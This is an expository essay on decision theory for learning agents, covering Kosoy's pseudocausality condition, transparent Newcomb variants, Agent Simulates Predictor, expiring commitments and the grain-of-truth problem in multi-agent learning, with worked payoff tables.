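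The new model enlarges the class of hypotheses an agent can have, but it doesn't explain how the agent comes to have the right one. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes its own analysis of these puzzles as "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. The more interesting question is whether an agent that starts with a suitably broad prior can learn the problem by facing it repeatedly. Gelb's results partly answer it. If the right hypothesis is among those the agent considers, any agent with low regret against all of them must eventually refuse the blackmailer and pay the mugger.

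### Pseudocausality

The method depends on harmful false predictions running some risk of a contradiction. *Pseudocausality* is the condition that makes sure they do. Let S(π) be the set of outcomes that can occur when the agent follows π and the predictor correctly expects π. Let C(π) be the set of all sequences of actions and observations in which every action is the one π prescribes, whether or not the observations could really occur. A problem satisfies pseudocausality if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

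if S(π) is contained in C(π*), then π is optimal too

This means that an agent following an inferior policy must have some chance of doing something that π* would not do. In counterfactual mugging, for example, π* is to pay, so an agent that refuses acts differently from π* whenever the coin lands heads, which happens half the time. A problem violates the condition if some inferior policy differs from π* only in situations that never arise under the inferior policy.

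The main theorem concerns agents that care about the distant future. Let γ be the time discount, and let V(π) be the discounted average reward that π really earns against the perfect predictor. Let W(π) now be the guarantee over all rounds, with the same discount. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, then

max W(π) − max V(π) → 0 as γ → 1

The theorem also implies that if a series of policies comes arbitrarily close to the highest guarantee as γ approaches 1, it comes arbitrarily close to the highest real reward. In this limit, an agent that treats the prediction as unknown and assumes the worst gets as much reward as it could have if it knew exactly how the predictor works.

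The first part of the proof shows that W(π) can never be higher than V(π), because the worst case covers all predictions, including the correct one. The second part, which is harder, shows that false predictions can't reduce the guarantee by much. Suppose the agent follows π* in every round, and an adversary chooses a prediction that leaves the agent with less than the optimal reward. If this could never lead to a contradiction, some inferior policy would produce only outcomes consistent with π*, which pseudocausality rules out. The adversary therefore risks a contradiction each time it makes such a prediction.

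Only finitely many predictions matter, so the probability of escaping contradiction in any round with a harmful prediction is at most some fixed number α below 1. After m harmful predictions, the chance of escaping every time is at most αᵐ. If α is 0.9, this bound falls below 1% after 44 harmful predictions. One contradiction removes the whole history from the calculation, including the losses from earlier rounds. The adversary can therefore make only a limited number of harmful predictions before a contradiction becomes very likely, and these hardly affect the average for an agent that values the distant future enough.

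Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging all satisfy pseudocausality, and *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* adds Death in Damascus. The theorem shows that the optimal policy for the model is the right thing to aim for, but it does not supply a learning algorithm or give a rate of learning.

### A full box that never appears

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses after seeing whether the box contains the million. The predictor can base its decision on what the agent would do in either situation, so there are at least two versions of the problem. In the *empty-box version*, the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. In the *full-box version*, it fills the box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

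| Policy | Empty-box version: guarantee | Empty-box version: real reward | Full-box version: guarantee | Full-box version: real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever it sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One box if empty, both if full | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both if empty, one box if full | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both, whatever it sees | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

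The model solves the empty-box version, where the best policy is to take only the predictor's box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. As Kosoy explained to Filan, a predictor can't show this agent an empty box, because the agent would take that box alone and falsify the prediction. The agent therefore always sees a full box, takes both, and collects $1,001,000.

In the full-box version, an agent that would take only the large box when it is full earns $1,000,000 a round. But the agent's hypothesis also allows for a predictor that falsely expects it to take both boxes. Such a predictor leaves the large box empty, so the agent never faces a full one and its actions never contradict the prediction, however many rounds it plays. The most it can guarantee itself is therefore the $1,000 it gets by taking both boxes when the large one is empty.

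Two policies give this guarantee, and they differ only in what the agent does if it sees a full box. The learner has no reason to prefer either. If it settles on taking both boxes whatever it sees, the real predictor leaves the box empty every time. The learner comes to expect this, gets $1,000 a round and has no regret under its hypothesis, although the other policy would earn $999,000 more a round. It never discovers that the other policy is better, because it never sees a full box.

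In both versions, the agent has to be willing to give up $1,000 in some situation. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* distinguishes them by what this willingness achieves. A perfect predictor causes no difficulty when the willingness makes a bad situation impossible, such as finding the box empty, but it does when the willingness is needed to make a good situation possible, such as finding the box full, because a false prediction then keeps the agent from reaching that situation.

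### How a fallible predictor helps

A small rate of predictor error fixes the full-box version. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing a full one, it still fills the box with probability ε. If that prediction is false and the agent would take only the full box, then with probability ε the agent sees a full box and contradicts the prediction.

The table compares the guarantees when ε is 1%, as undiscounted averages per round. A history that contains a contradiction counts as $1,001,000 per round.

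| Number of rounds | Both if empty, one box if full | Both, whatever it sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 10 | $97,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $964,000 | $11,000 |

In a single round the policies still tie despite the error. Over many rounds, the guarantee for taking one box when it is full approaches the $1,000,000 that the policy earns. The problem now satisfies pseudocausality, because an agent that takes both boxes will sometimes see a full box and act differently from the best policy.

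The number of rounds required is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the predictor errs once in a billion rounds, the theorem still applies, but an agent that plays a thousand rounds gets almost no benefit from it. The errors also help only if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. If it only ever left the box empty by mistake, an agent that takes both boxes would still never see a full one.

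### When the agent already knows the rule

The difficulty with the full-box version comes from the form of the hypothesis rather than from worst-case reasoning. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also allows hypotheses that map the agent's complete policy directly to a set of possible outcomes. For a single predictor problem, maximin with such a hypothesis recommends the same policy as updateless decision theory. In the full-box version, the agent then knows that a policy of taking one box when both are full earns $1,000,000, and it has no false predictions to consider.

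Aryal and colleagues gave the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy to an agent of this kind. It considers a grid of values for p, its probability of taking one box, picks the best and draws an action from that policy. The environment receives both the policy and the action. The table shows average rewards when the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always both boxes |
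|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 55% | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, one-boxing above the 55% threshold and two-boxing below it. Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, including when the agent has to randomise.

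However, this agent did not learn to one-box, since its observations never changed its beliefs. Worst-case reasoning made no difference, because with a known accuracy an ordinary calculation of expected reward for each p gives the same answer. The simulation shows that their program can solve a decision problem in which the reward depends on the policy, but it does not show how an agent would discover that it faced such a problem.

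### Is an untestable problem unfair?

A problem in which a demon kills everyone who uses causal decision theory is not evidence against that theory, so decision theorists need a way to tell which problems are fair tests. Causal theorists have used this point to defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, that some fairness condition is necessary but doesn't excuse two-boxing there.

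Kosoy proposes making pseudocausality part of the condition. On this view, we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed in the full-box version with a perfect predictor. This is a precise form of the claim that a problem is a fair test only if an agent could learn what it needs to know about the problem.

There are good reasons to regard this as a discovery about rationality. The definition refers only to the outcomes each policy can produce and how good they are, not to the agent's decision theory. It also doesn't excuse every failure. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging all count as fair, and each is a problem on which at least one established theory does badly. Unfair problems are excluded for much the same reason that traps are excluded from learning problems. It seems unreasonable to blame a learner for missing something its experience could not have revealed. Since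 real predictors make mistakes, the excluded problems may also never occur in their pure form.

Kosoy also argues more specifically that a learner that sees something impossible under one of its hypotheses has to discard that hypothesis and rely on the others. We therefore can't also ask it to keep following the plan that the discarded hypothesis recommended. But this argument seems to apply to the empty-box version too, even though that version satisfies pseudocausality. The best policy there earns $1,001,000 because of what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, though an agent with that policy never sees one. If the agent reacted to an empty box by discarding its hypothesis and taking both boxes, a perfect predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty.

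The history of the idea supports a less flattering interpretation, that pseudocausality is a way to exclude counterexamples. In 2019, when Kosoy's theory couldn't handle counterfactual mugging without commitments, Kosoy was not convinced that the problem was fair. Gelb's model handles the problem, which now passes the pseudocausality test. Kosoy has since noted that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition for *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the framework that avoids giving the agent a privileged place in the universe. An agent of that type would take one box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem.

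The physicalist agent has difficulty with other problems. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a red or green light and presses one of two buttons before it chooses between the boxes. The predictor fills the opaque box if the agent would take only that box after seeing green and pressing at least one of the buttons, but the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, so it gets both prizes. The physicalist agent might take both boxes after either colour, because a green light would make it doubt everything it had assumed about the world. The distinction between fair and unfair problems has therefore been revised twice to match what the current theory can solve.

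A learner could succeed in the full-box version. In Gelb's model, the predictor responds to the agent's policy in each round, so an agent could try each of the four policies in the earlier table for a while. It would soon discover that two of them pay $1,000,000. Kosoy objects that blind trial and error ignores any regularities in the problem. Even the small Markov game described earlier had about a million policies to try. This is a strong point about efficiency, but Kosoy also suspects that an impossibility theorem holds for problems that violate pseudocausality. Any such theorem would have to exclude learners that keep a record of their own policies.

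Some philosophers would say that the learner has not failed. One of them, Arntzenius, calls people who favour one-boxing in the transparent problem "insane", as Greene mentions. But this defence is awkward for a learner that takes one box when it can't see inside. Greene cites a principle from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve: if people can infer that they would always prefer a certain option with full information, they should choose it without that information. An agent that would take both boxes whatever it saw should then also take both when the box is opaque. The infra-Bayesian learner can end up taking both in the full-box version and one in the original problem. To justify the difference, its defenders have to appeal to what an agent can test.

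The line is harder to defend as a boundary of rationality when the predictor's error rate is tiny. A problem counts as fair if the predictor wrongly fills the box once in a billion rounds, but unfair if it never does. Over a thousand rounds, an agent would almost certainly have the same experiences with either predictor. If it is rational to take one box from the fallible predictor, it is hard to see why the same choice with the perfect one should be exempt from judgment.

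Pseudocausality is best understood as a result about learners whose hypotheses cover only their actions and observations, and who prepare for the worst prediction consistent with those hypotheses. It identifies a large class of problems where this pessimism does not reduce their long-run payoff. It is a condition of fairness for every agent only if rational agents must form their beliefs this way, which the theorem does not establish. Someone who has read the rules of the full-box version can work out which policy earns $1,000,000, and calling the problem unfair does not help them decide what to do if they face it.

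## Decisions faced only once

An agent that faces a choice only once can't compare policies and correct its mistakes the way a learner can when it meets a problem many times. If someone has already predicted the agent's choice, the agent can't learn from a later reward to choose differently.

*Embedded Agency* gives an example that requires only a perceptive opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes. They play once. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at reasoning about her.

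Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob can't tell what it is, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents, so showing it seems better. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs 25 cents. Before the draw, Alice would like to commit to hiding her card, even though she would like to be free to show it once she has drawn a low one.

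Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that looked best before any evidence came in, which here means hiding a low card. An updateless agent acts as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make. If Alice and Bob played every day, Bob would come to know her habits, and she could learn from his guesses that showing low cards left her worse off. In a single game, she has to work this out by reasoning.

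### Agent Simulates Predictor

Demski put a harder case to Kosoy in the thread under Finnveden's essay. In *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out whether the opaque box is full before choosing. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor is too slow to simulate the agent fully, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A slower agent, unable to work out the prediction, might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

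*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length, using the standard axioms of set theory, and fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent uses the weaker axioms of arithmetic but has no limit on proof length. It looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

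Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can retrace it step by step. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor's stronger axioms let it prove this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent succeeds when the two swap methods. It now has a limited search and the stronger axioms, so it can't retrace what the predictor does, but it can prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound and that the predictor will therefore foresee its choice. The agent proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box. One commenter noted that the agent in the losing case can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it is right to take both boxes. If so, the agent loses because it has no grounds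 for trusting the predictor, as well as because it has more computing power.

The same thing can happen between two players. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes another of Slepnev's games, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who expects the agent to respond to the simulation as well as it can should write 9, because the agent then does best by writing 1.

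### What a steep discount justifies

Kosoy replied to Demski that the right choice depends on how the weak predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent will learn that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, not its behaviour, the agent will end up taking both boxes. Kosoy doubted that this second case was a fair test, and had once joked about a "predictor" that was a single line of code that always defects, with a comment saying it does so only because it knows the other player will. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough.

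Demski then supposed that the predictor does learn from past choices, but visits so rarely that the agent hardly cares about the next visit. In a two-round example, the clear box holds 1, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and a reward in round two counts for only γ = 0.05 of the same reward in round one. A *copying* predictor, like the reactive host, starts with the opaque box empty and fills it only after a round in which the agent took one box. A *reading* predictor works out the agent's whole policy before round one, and fills the opaque box in each round where it expects the agent to take one box.

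| Round one, round two | Copying predictor | Reading predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One box, one box | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| One box, both boxes | 0.55 | 10.05 |
| Both boxes, one box | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Both boxes, both boxes | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Kosoy is right that two-boxing against the copying predictor gets a steeply discounting agent what it wants, because such an agent prefers to sacrifice the future for the present. Taking one box in round one gives up 1 now for 10 later, and the 10 is worth only 0.5 to this agent. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.1. If the agent could make a commitment that the predictor sees, it should take both boxes in round one and commit to taking one box in round two, which is worth 1.5.

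Demski thought that an agent that would welcome such a commitment was at odds with itself, and compared it to someone with hyperbolic discounting, who might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The comparison doesn't quite work, because with a constant γ the relative weight of two dates never changes, and the conflict would arise even with γ equal to 1. In round one, the agent would like to be bound to take one box in round two, because a predictor that saw the commitment would fill the box. By round two, the predictor has already filled it, and the agent would rather take both.

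Demski's case is much stronger with the reading predictor. Demski asked Kosoy to imagine that the agent and the predictor both think for a while before round one, so that the predictor is likely to be right from the start. Taking one box each time is then worth 10 + 10γ and taking both is worth 1 + γ, so one-boxing is worth more for every γ. The reward comes in the same round as the choice, so even an impatient agent has no reason to give it up. Demski said that the two-boxer can imagine the one-boxing strategy and have regret with respect to it.

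Policy regret already captures this difference. With the discount applied, an agent that always takes both boxes has a policy regret of zero against the copying predictor and 9.45 against the reading predictor. But an agent that meets the reading predictor only once or twice cannot reduce its regret by trial and error.

The last round causes trouble even for a patient agent. Suppose there are 100 rounds, no discounting, and a predictor that foresees each choice by reasoning about the agent. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so an agent that treats the prediction as settled takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty, whatever happened earlier. The choice in round 99 therefore can't affect round 100, so the agent takes both boxes there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent earns 100 in total, while an agent that predictably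 takes one box earns 1,000. This doesn't happen with the copying predictor, because it can't foresee the final choice. Against it, the agent can take one box 99 times and both boxes at the end, for a total of 991.

Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the reading predictor is right the first time. Kosoy also objected that a much more powerful agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor couldn't be reliably right. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to. However, an agent that knows the box is full has a motive, because it gains by taking both boxes. Demski's answer therefore works only if the agent settles its choice before it works out the prediction.

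### Deciding before thinking further

Demski therefore proposes treating deliberation as something that takes time. Even a slow predictor can see the early part of a fast agent's reasoning. If the agent decides during that part and refines its beliefs afterwards, the predictor can respond to the decision.

Demski had outlined a procedure of this kind in 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent uses Garrabrant induction, the trading method that puts probabilities on unproved mathematical statements. It runs the method briefly, picks the policy that looks best then, and runs the method for much longer to carry out the policy. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction when it picks its policy, but it can see that the predictor will respond to its pick, so it does best to pick one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95%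 sure of one-boxing, the agent can choose to one-box with a probability slightly above 95%.

The agent has to pick before it knows the prediction, but if it picks too early, its beliefs are close to nonsense, because Garrabrant induction guarantees little about its early probabilities. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* calls the method "just a dirty trick" and offers no principle for finding the right moment.

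Sometimes there may be no right moment for an agent to settle on a choice. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants a robot that plants flowers, and switches it on only after predicting from its program that it will plant them. The robot dislikes planting, but would rather plant than never exist. It has to settle on planting before it can infer that it exists, which it could do from almost any observation. The method also fails on a puzzle in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. However slowly the early stage grows, the agent eventually finds an argument against crossing and stops using the bridge.

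An agent also needs some way to discover that deciding early helps. In the exchange with Kosoy, Demski suggested giving the agent the source code of the whole situation, including its own code and the predictor's. The agent would spend the first part of its thinking time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same general type, trying only to do well in each one. It might notice that deciding early helps when a predictor is watching, and apply this to the real problem. If it noticed too late, Demski thought its best option was probably to take both boxes.

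In this way, a game that the agent plays once can resemble a repeated game, with imagined rounds replacing real ones. Similarly, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games, limited mostly by thinking time rather than experience. Demski accepts that we can only judge such an agent over a sequence of problems, since any learner may get a particular one wrong. But the agent shouldn't be told the sequence, because most of its task is deciding which other problems resemble the present one, and a designer who supplies a list of them has already done that part.

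### Judging agents by their guarantees

Kosoy judges algorithms by the regret bounds they meet, and in a separate discussion with Demski objected to starting from their internal workings. On this view, there is no category of "learning-theoretic agents" that get things wrong on the first try and that agents using logic could outdo. If learning theory shows that no agent can have some property, then agents that reason logically can't have it either, and it should be possible to state any advantage they do have as a guarantee. Kosoy also pointed out that even a chess player has to learn the rules somehow. Demski replied that an agent may have enough experience to know the rules but far too little to play well.

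Kosoy proposed a way to make reasoning before experience precise, called *Turing reinforcement learning*. The agent is connected to a computer, can run any program for a limited time, and learns from the outputs as it learns from other observations. Suppose floods follow a pattern that a short program can calculate, but the program takes a day to run and the agent gets only an hour's warning. A much longer program gives the same answers in a minute. The agent would need to see very many floods to learn the longer program from them alone. But on idle days it can compare the two programs' outputs, and so be ready to use the faster one when the next flood comes. Kosoy thought this could lead to a provable guarantee with separate requirements for experience of the world and experience of computations, but had not worked out the details.

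Kosoy then applied the idea to Agent Simulates Predictor. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs too much computation for the predictor to run it too. The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that the box will be full if it runs no such program and takes one box. If nothing the agent does can exploit the predictor, no other hypothesis guarantees more, so the agent comes to take one box. It learns when not to think, much as Demski wanted, but it does so over many real rounds, and Kosoy's argument doesn't cover what it does in the first.

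For games between agents that can read each other's source code, Kosoy would study a population of learners that meet in pairs to play a single game. Two agents may never meet again, but each agent plays many games, so it faces a repeated problem and can learn how to interpret code.

Kosoy also described a game played only once in which the repetition happens while the players' programs run. Two players each submit a program that can simulate the other's. At every step, each program has a provisional answer, and there is a fixed chance that the run stops and the current answers become the players' moves. One program starts with "cooperate" and then copies the other's latest answer, as tit-for-tat would. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier and a one-step delay in copying, no rival program can gain by defecting against it as long as the chance of stopping at each step is at most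 1/3. This supports Demski's view that a single game can work like a repeated one. However, the programs must not know which step is the last, because cooperation would then unravel.

Each of Kosoy's proposals relies on some repetition that the original description left out. This works well for most choices that people call unique, since a person buying their only house has bought other things and heard about other houses. It works less well for Demski's last round, because even an agent that has learned a great deal from similar cases can get that one choice wrong and still satisfy a bound on its total regret.

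### Commitments and when they should lapse

Alice would gain from a commitment because Bob can work out that she has made it. In general, a commitment helps when someone else will respond to it and the agent would otherwise be tempted to change course. It is dangerous because it also stops the agent from changing course after learning something important.

Agents that understand this may race each other to commit. If two drivers are heading straight for each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each driver also has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, since a driver who realises that the other has already committed does best to swerve. If both reason like this, they crash. Updateless agents are especially prone to such races because they want to settle their policy before they learn what anyone else will do.

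Updateless agents also depend heavily on their priors. As *Embedded Agency* points out, updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. If an agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, its earlier self knew too little to decide everything.

Demski examines this problem in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. In one example, an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on current evidence. On Earth, someone offers the agent the counterfactual mugging described earlier, where a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. If the lizards' reward for refusing is larger than that, the updateless agent refuses to pay, even though it can see that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad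 prior contains many strange worlds like Lizard World, and an updateless agent never stops taking them into account.

In another example, the mugger returns every week to ask for $100, each time because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent that pays once will pay every time, because each payment looks as good under its prior as the first. After 100 weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that it has known for almost two years did not happen. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay the first time would have doubts by then.

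Demski and Kosoy discussed several ways to make commitments expire:

- The agent names a time limit when it makes the commitment.
- The agent names a date on which it will set the time limit.
- The agent counts down through the *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. From the first infinite ordinal, for example, its next step must be to some finite number of its choice, and it counts down from there. The commitment is certain to end, but nobody can say in advance when.

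*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* suggests a gradual alternative called *Eventual Learning*. The agent always chooses the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Suppose that in week t the agent uses its beliefs from week t/2. If it learned the result of the mugger's coin toss in week 10, it would stop paying in week 20. If the mugger tossed a new coin each week, the agent could keep paying, because its older beliefs would never include the latest toss. Lizard World would also stop influencing the agent's choices once those older beliefs included enough evidence that the agent is on Earth.

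Demski doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. A serious objection to it is that the agent's original prior favoured paying every week, so an agent that can foresee its change of mind has a reason to prevent it. Demski answers that this objection assumes the prior should be trusted. We set up puzzles so that the prior describes the situation correctly, but a real agent starts with a prior full of mistakes and may do well to abandon it.

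All these schemes leave open how long a commitment should last. An agent loses most of the benefit of commitments that expire quickly, but very long ones leave it stuck with its early mistakes. Demski would like to judge a scheme by whether it helps achieve a good regret bound. So, at least on commitments, Demski wants the same kind of standard as Kosoy. But they lack an agreed definition of regret that counts missed commitments without rewarding foolish ones.

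### One choice or a whole procedure

Demski has since argued, in *Coherent Care*, that a single decision-point, with its one set of beliefs and options, is the wrong thing to assess because it doesn't explain how such an agent came to be there. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, someone who knows they follow causal theorists' advice to smoke would smoke with or without the lesion that causes cancer, so their smoking isn't evidence about their health. We can't put this person into the usual version of the problem and also give them accurate beliefs.

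Demski therefore wants to test a complete decision procedure on a problem, provided that the beliefs it receives match the results. In this view, an agent is a large collection of choices with a shared purpose, and good advice shouldn't make them work against each other. Alice's choice to show a low card saves her 25 cents when the card is low and costs her 75 cents when it is high.

The conclusion depends on how we define the condition. If the predictor may ask what the agent would do on seeing something that never happens, updateless agents do best. Demski also considers a stricter condition, under which an agent in such a hypothetical case must be aware that it might exist only in the predictor's imagination. Theories that tell agents to act on current evidence do better under this condition. Updateless theory also has a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, because someone has to supply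 the agent's prior as well as its present beliefs.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the opposite view. He holds that when the boxes are transparent, the rational choice is to take both, though he accepts that people who irrationally take one usually end up far richer. In his view, whether a particular choice is rational is a separate question from how well a pattern of behaviour turns out.

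This defence is most persuasive when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor in the empty-box version of the transparent problem is wrong 1% of the time. An agent that would leave the $1,000 if the large box were empty, and take everything if it were full, earns $990,990 on average. An agent that always takes both boxes earns $11,000 on average. But the first agent finds the large box empty one time in a hundred, and under its policy it then leaves with nothing, although it can see that leaving the $1,000 will not fill the box. If the predictor were perfect, Demski could say that such an agent never ends up in this position.

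A defender of acting on present evidence can say that this agent is now making a pointless sacrifice, whatever the merits of the policy that led to it. A drawback of this position is that rational agents will pay in advance to stop themselves from choosing rationally later. Both sides can accept every figure in the example, and an agent could learn all of them by watching other people face the predictor. The agent would still have to decide whether to compare policies or the two acts available to it.

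## When the other agents are learning too

While the agent studies another learner, that learner changes its own policy as it finds out more about the agent, unlike a predictor that follows a fixed rule. Most guarantees for reactive environments don't cover this case, because they assume that the opponent responds by a fixed rule or soon forgets the past, and a learner may do neither.

### A hypothesis class that has to contain itself

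Suppose Alice has a list of policies that Bob might be using, and Bob has a list for Alice. Each gives every policy on their list some probability and plays a best response to the mixture. Alice's best response may be missing from Bob's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding it doesn't help. The addition changes what Bob expects, so his best response may change to one that is missing from Alice's list. If Alice adds that one, her own best response may change again. The process can end only when each agent's best response is already on the other's list.

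The players can't solve this problem by simulating each other. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that simulation fails when two programs each need the other's output. Kosoy argued against realizability on the grounds that an agent's hypotheses must be easier to compute than the agent itself. Two equally powerful agents can't both meet this condition when modeling each other, because each would have to be easier to compute than the other.

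### What a grain of truth achieves

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) gives conditions under which learners come to play approximately this way. The players repeat a game forever, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each starts with beliefs about the others' policies, revises them by Bayes' rule, and maximises expected discounted reward. Crucially, each player's beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the others' actual policies. Then for any ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the players behave almost exactly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

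The first half of the argument shows that Alice learns to predict Bob's moves. If she gives his true policy a prior probability of 1/1,000, then the probability she gives to any sequence of his moves is at least 1/1,000 of the true one. Each time her forecast gives Bob's move only half its true probability, this ratio halves. Ten halvings would take it below 1/1,000, so there can be at most nine, unless rounds in which she gives his move more than its true probability offset some of them. Her forecasts must therefore become accurate, even though Bob keeps changing his behaviour in response to hers.

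Alice's forecasts may be accurate about everything that happens but wrong about how Bob would respond to a move she never makes, and that wrong belief may be why she never makes it. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by proving that some true Nash equilibrium would produce the same play. Meulemans and colleagues note that this equivalence fails in more general settings, where players may see only part of what the others do.

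*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. Each policy cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Two Bayesian players with priors over this class either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever, depending on those priors.

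If we add tit-for-tat to the class, the class no longer contains the best responses to itself. An agent that has defected and now faces defection may think its opponent is playing tit-for-tat. It would then be worth giving up a point by cooperating for one round to see whether the opponent returns to cooperating. A policy that defects, cooperates once and then waits to see how the opponent responds is not in the class. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a reasonably large class that contains the best responses to itself.

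### Matching pennies

Alice and Bob each turn a penny to heads or tails. Alice wins if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose at random with equal probability.

Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, starts with a uniform prior over the bias, and cares only about the present round. Alice then plays whichever side Bob has shown more often, and Bob plays the opposite of whichever side Alice has shown more often. If ties go to heads, the first ten rounds are:

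| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| Bob | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H |
| Winner | Alice | Bob | Bob | Alice | Alice | Alice | Bob | Bob | Bob | Bob |

Before round 10, Alice thinks the probability that Bob will play heads is 5/11, although he is certain to. Neither player is tossing a coin, so the true policies are outside both sets of beliefs. The runs also get longer as the game goes on. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use a similar example to explain John Nachbar's objection to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Nachbar argued that in games like this one, it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses.

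Nachbar's general result applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who has to move first, without randomising, does worse than one who can respond. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it as a conflict between four conditions on a class of policies:

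- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions.
- For every randomising policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always picks an action to which the randomising one gives at least a certain minimum probability.
- The class always contains a nearly best response.

The conflict is easiest to see when Alice doesn't randomise. Her policy then maps each history to heads or tails. If Bob used the same policy with the two outputs swapped, he would differ from her in every round and always win. But if the swapped policy were among the hypotheses she can learn, she would come to predict it and start winning. So her hypotheses have to leave out Bob's best policy, even though it is a trivial variation on her own.

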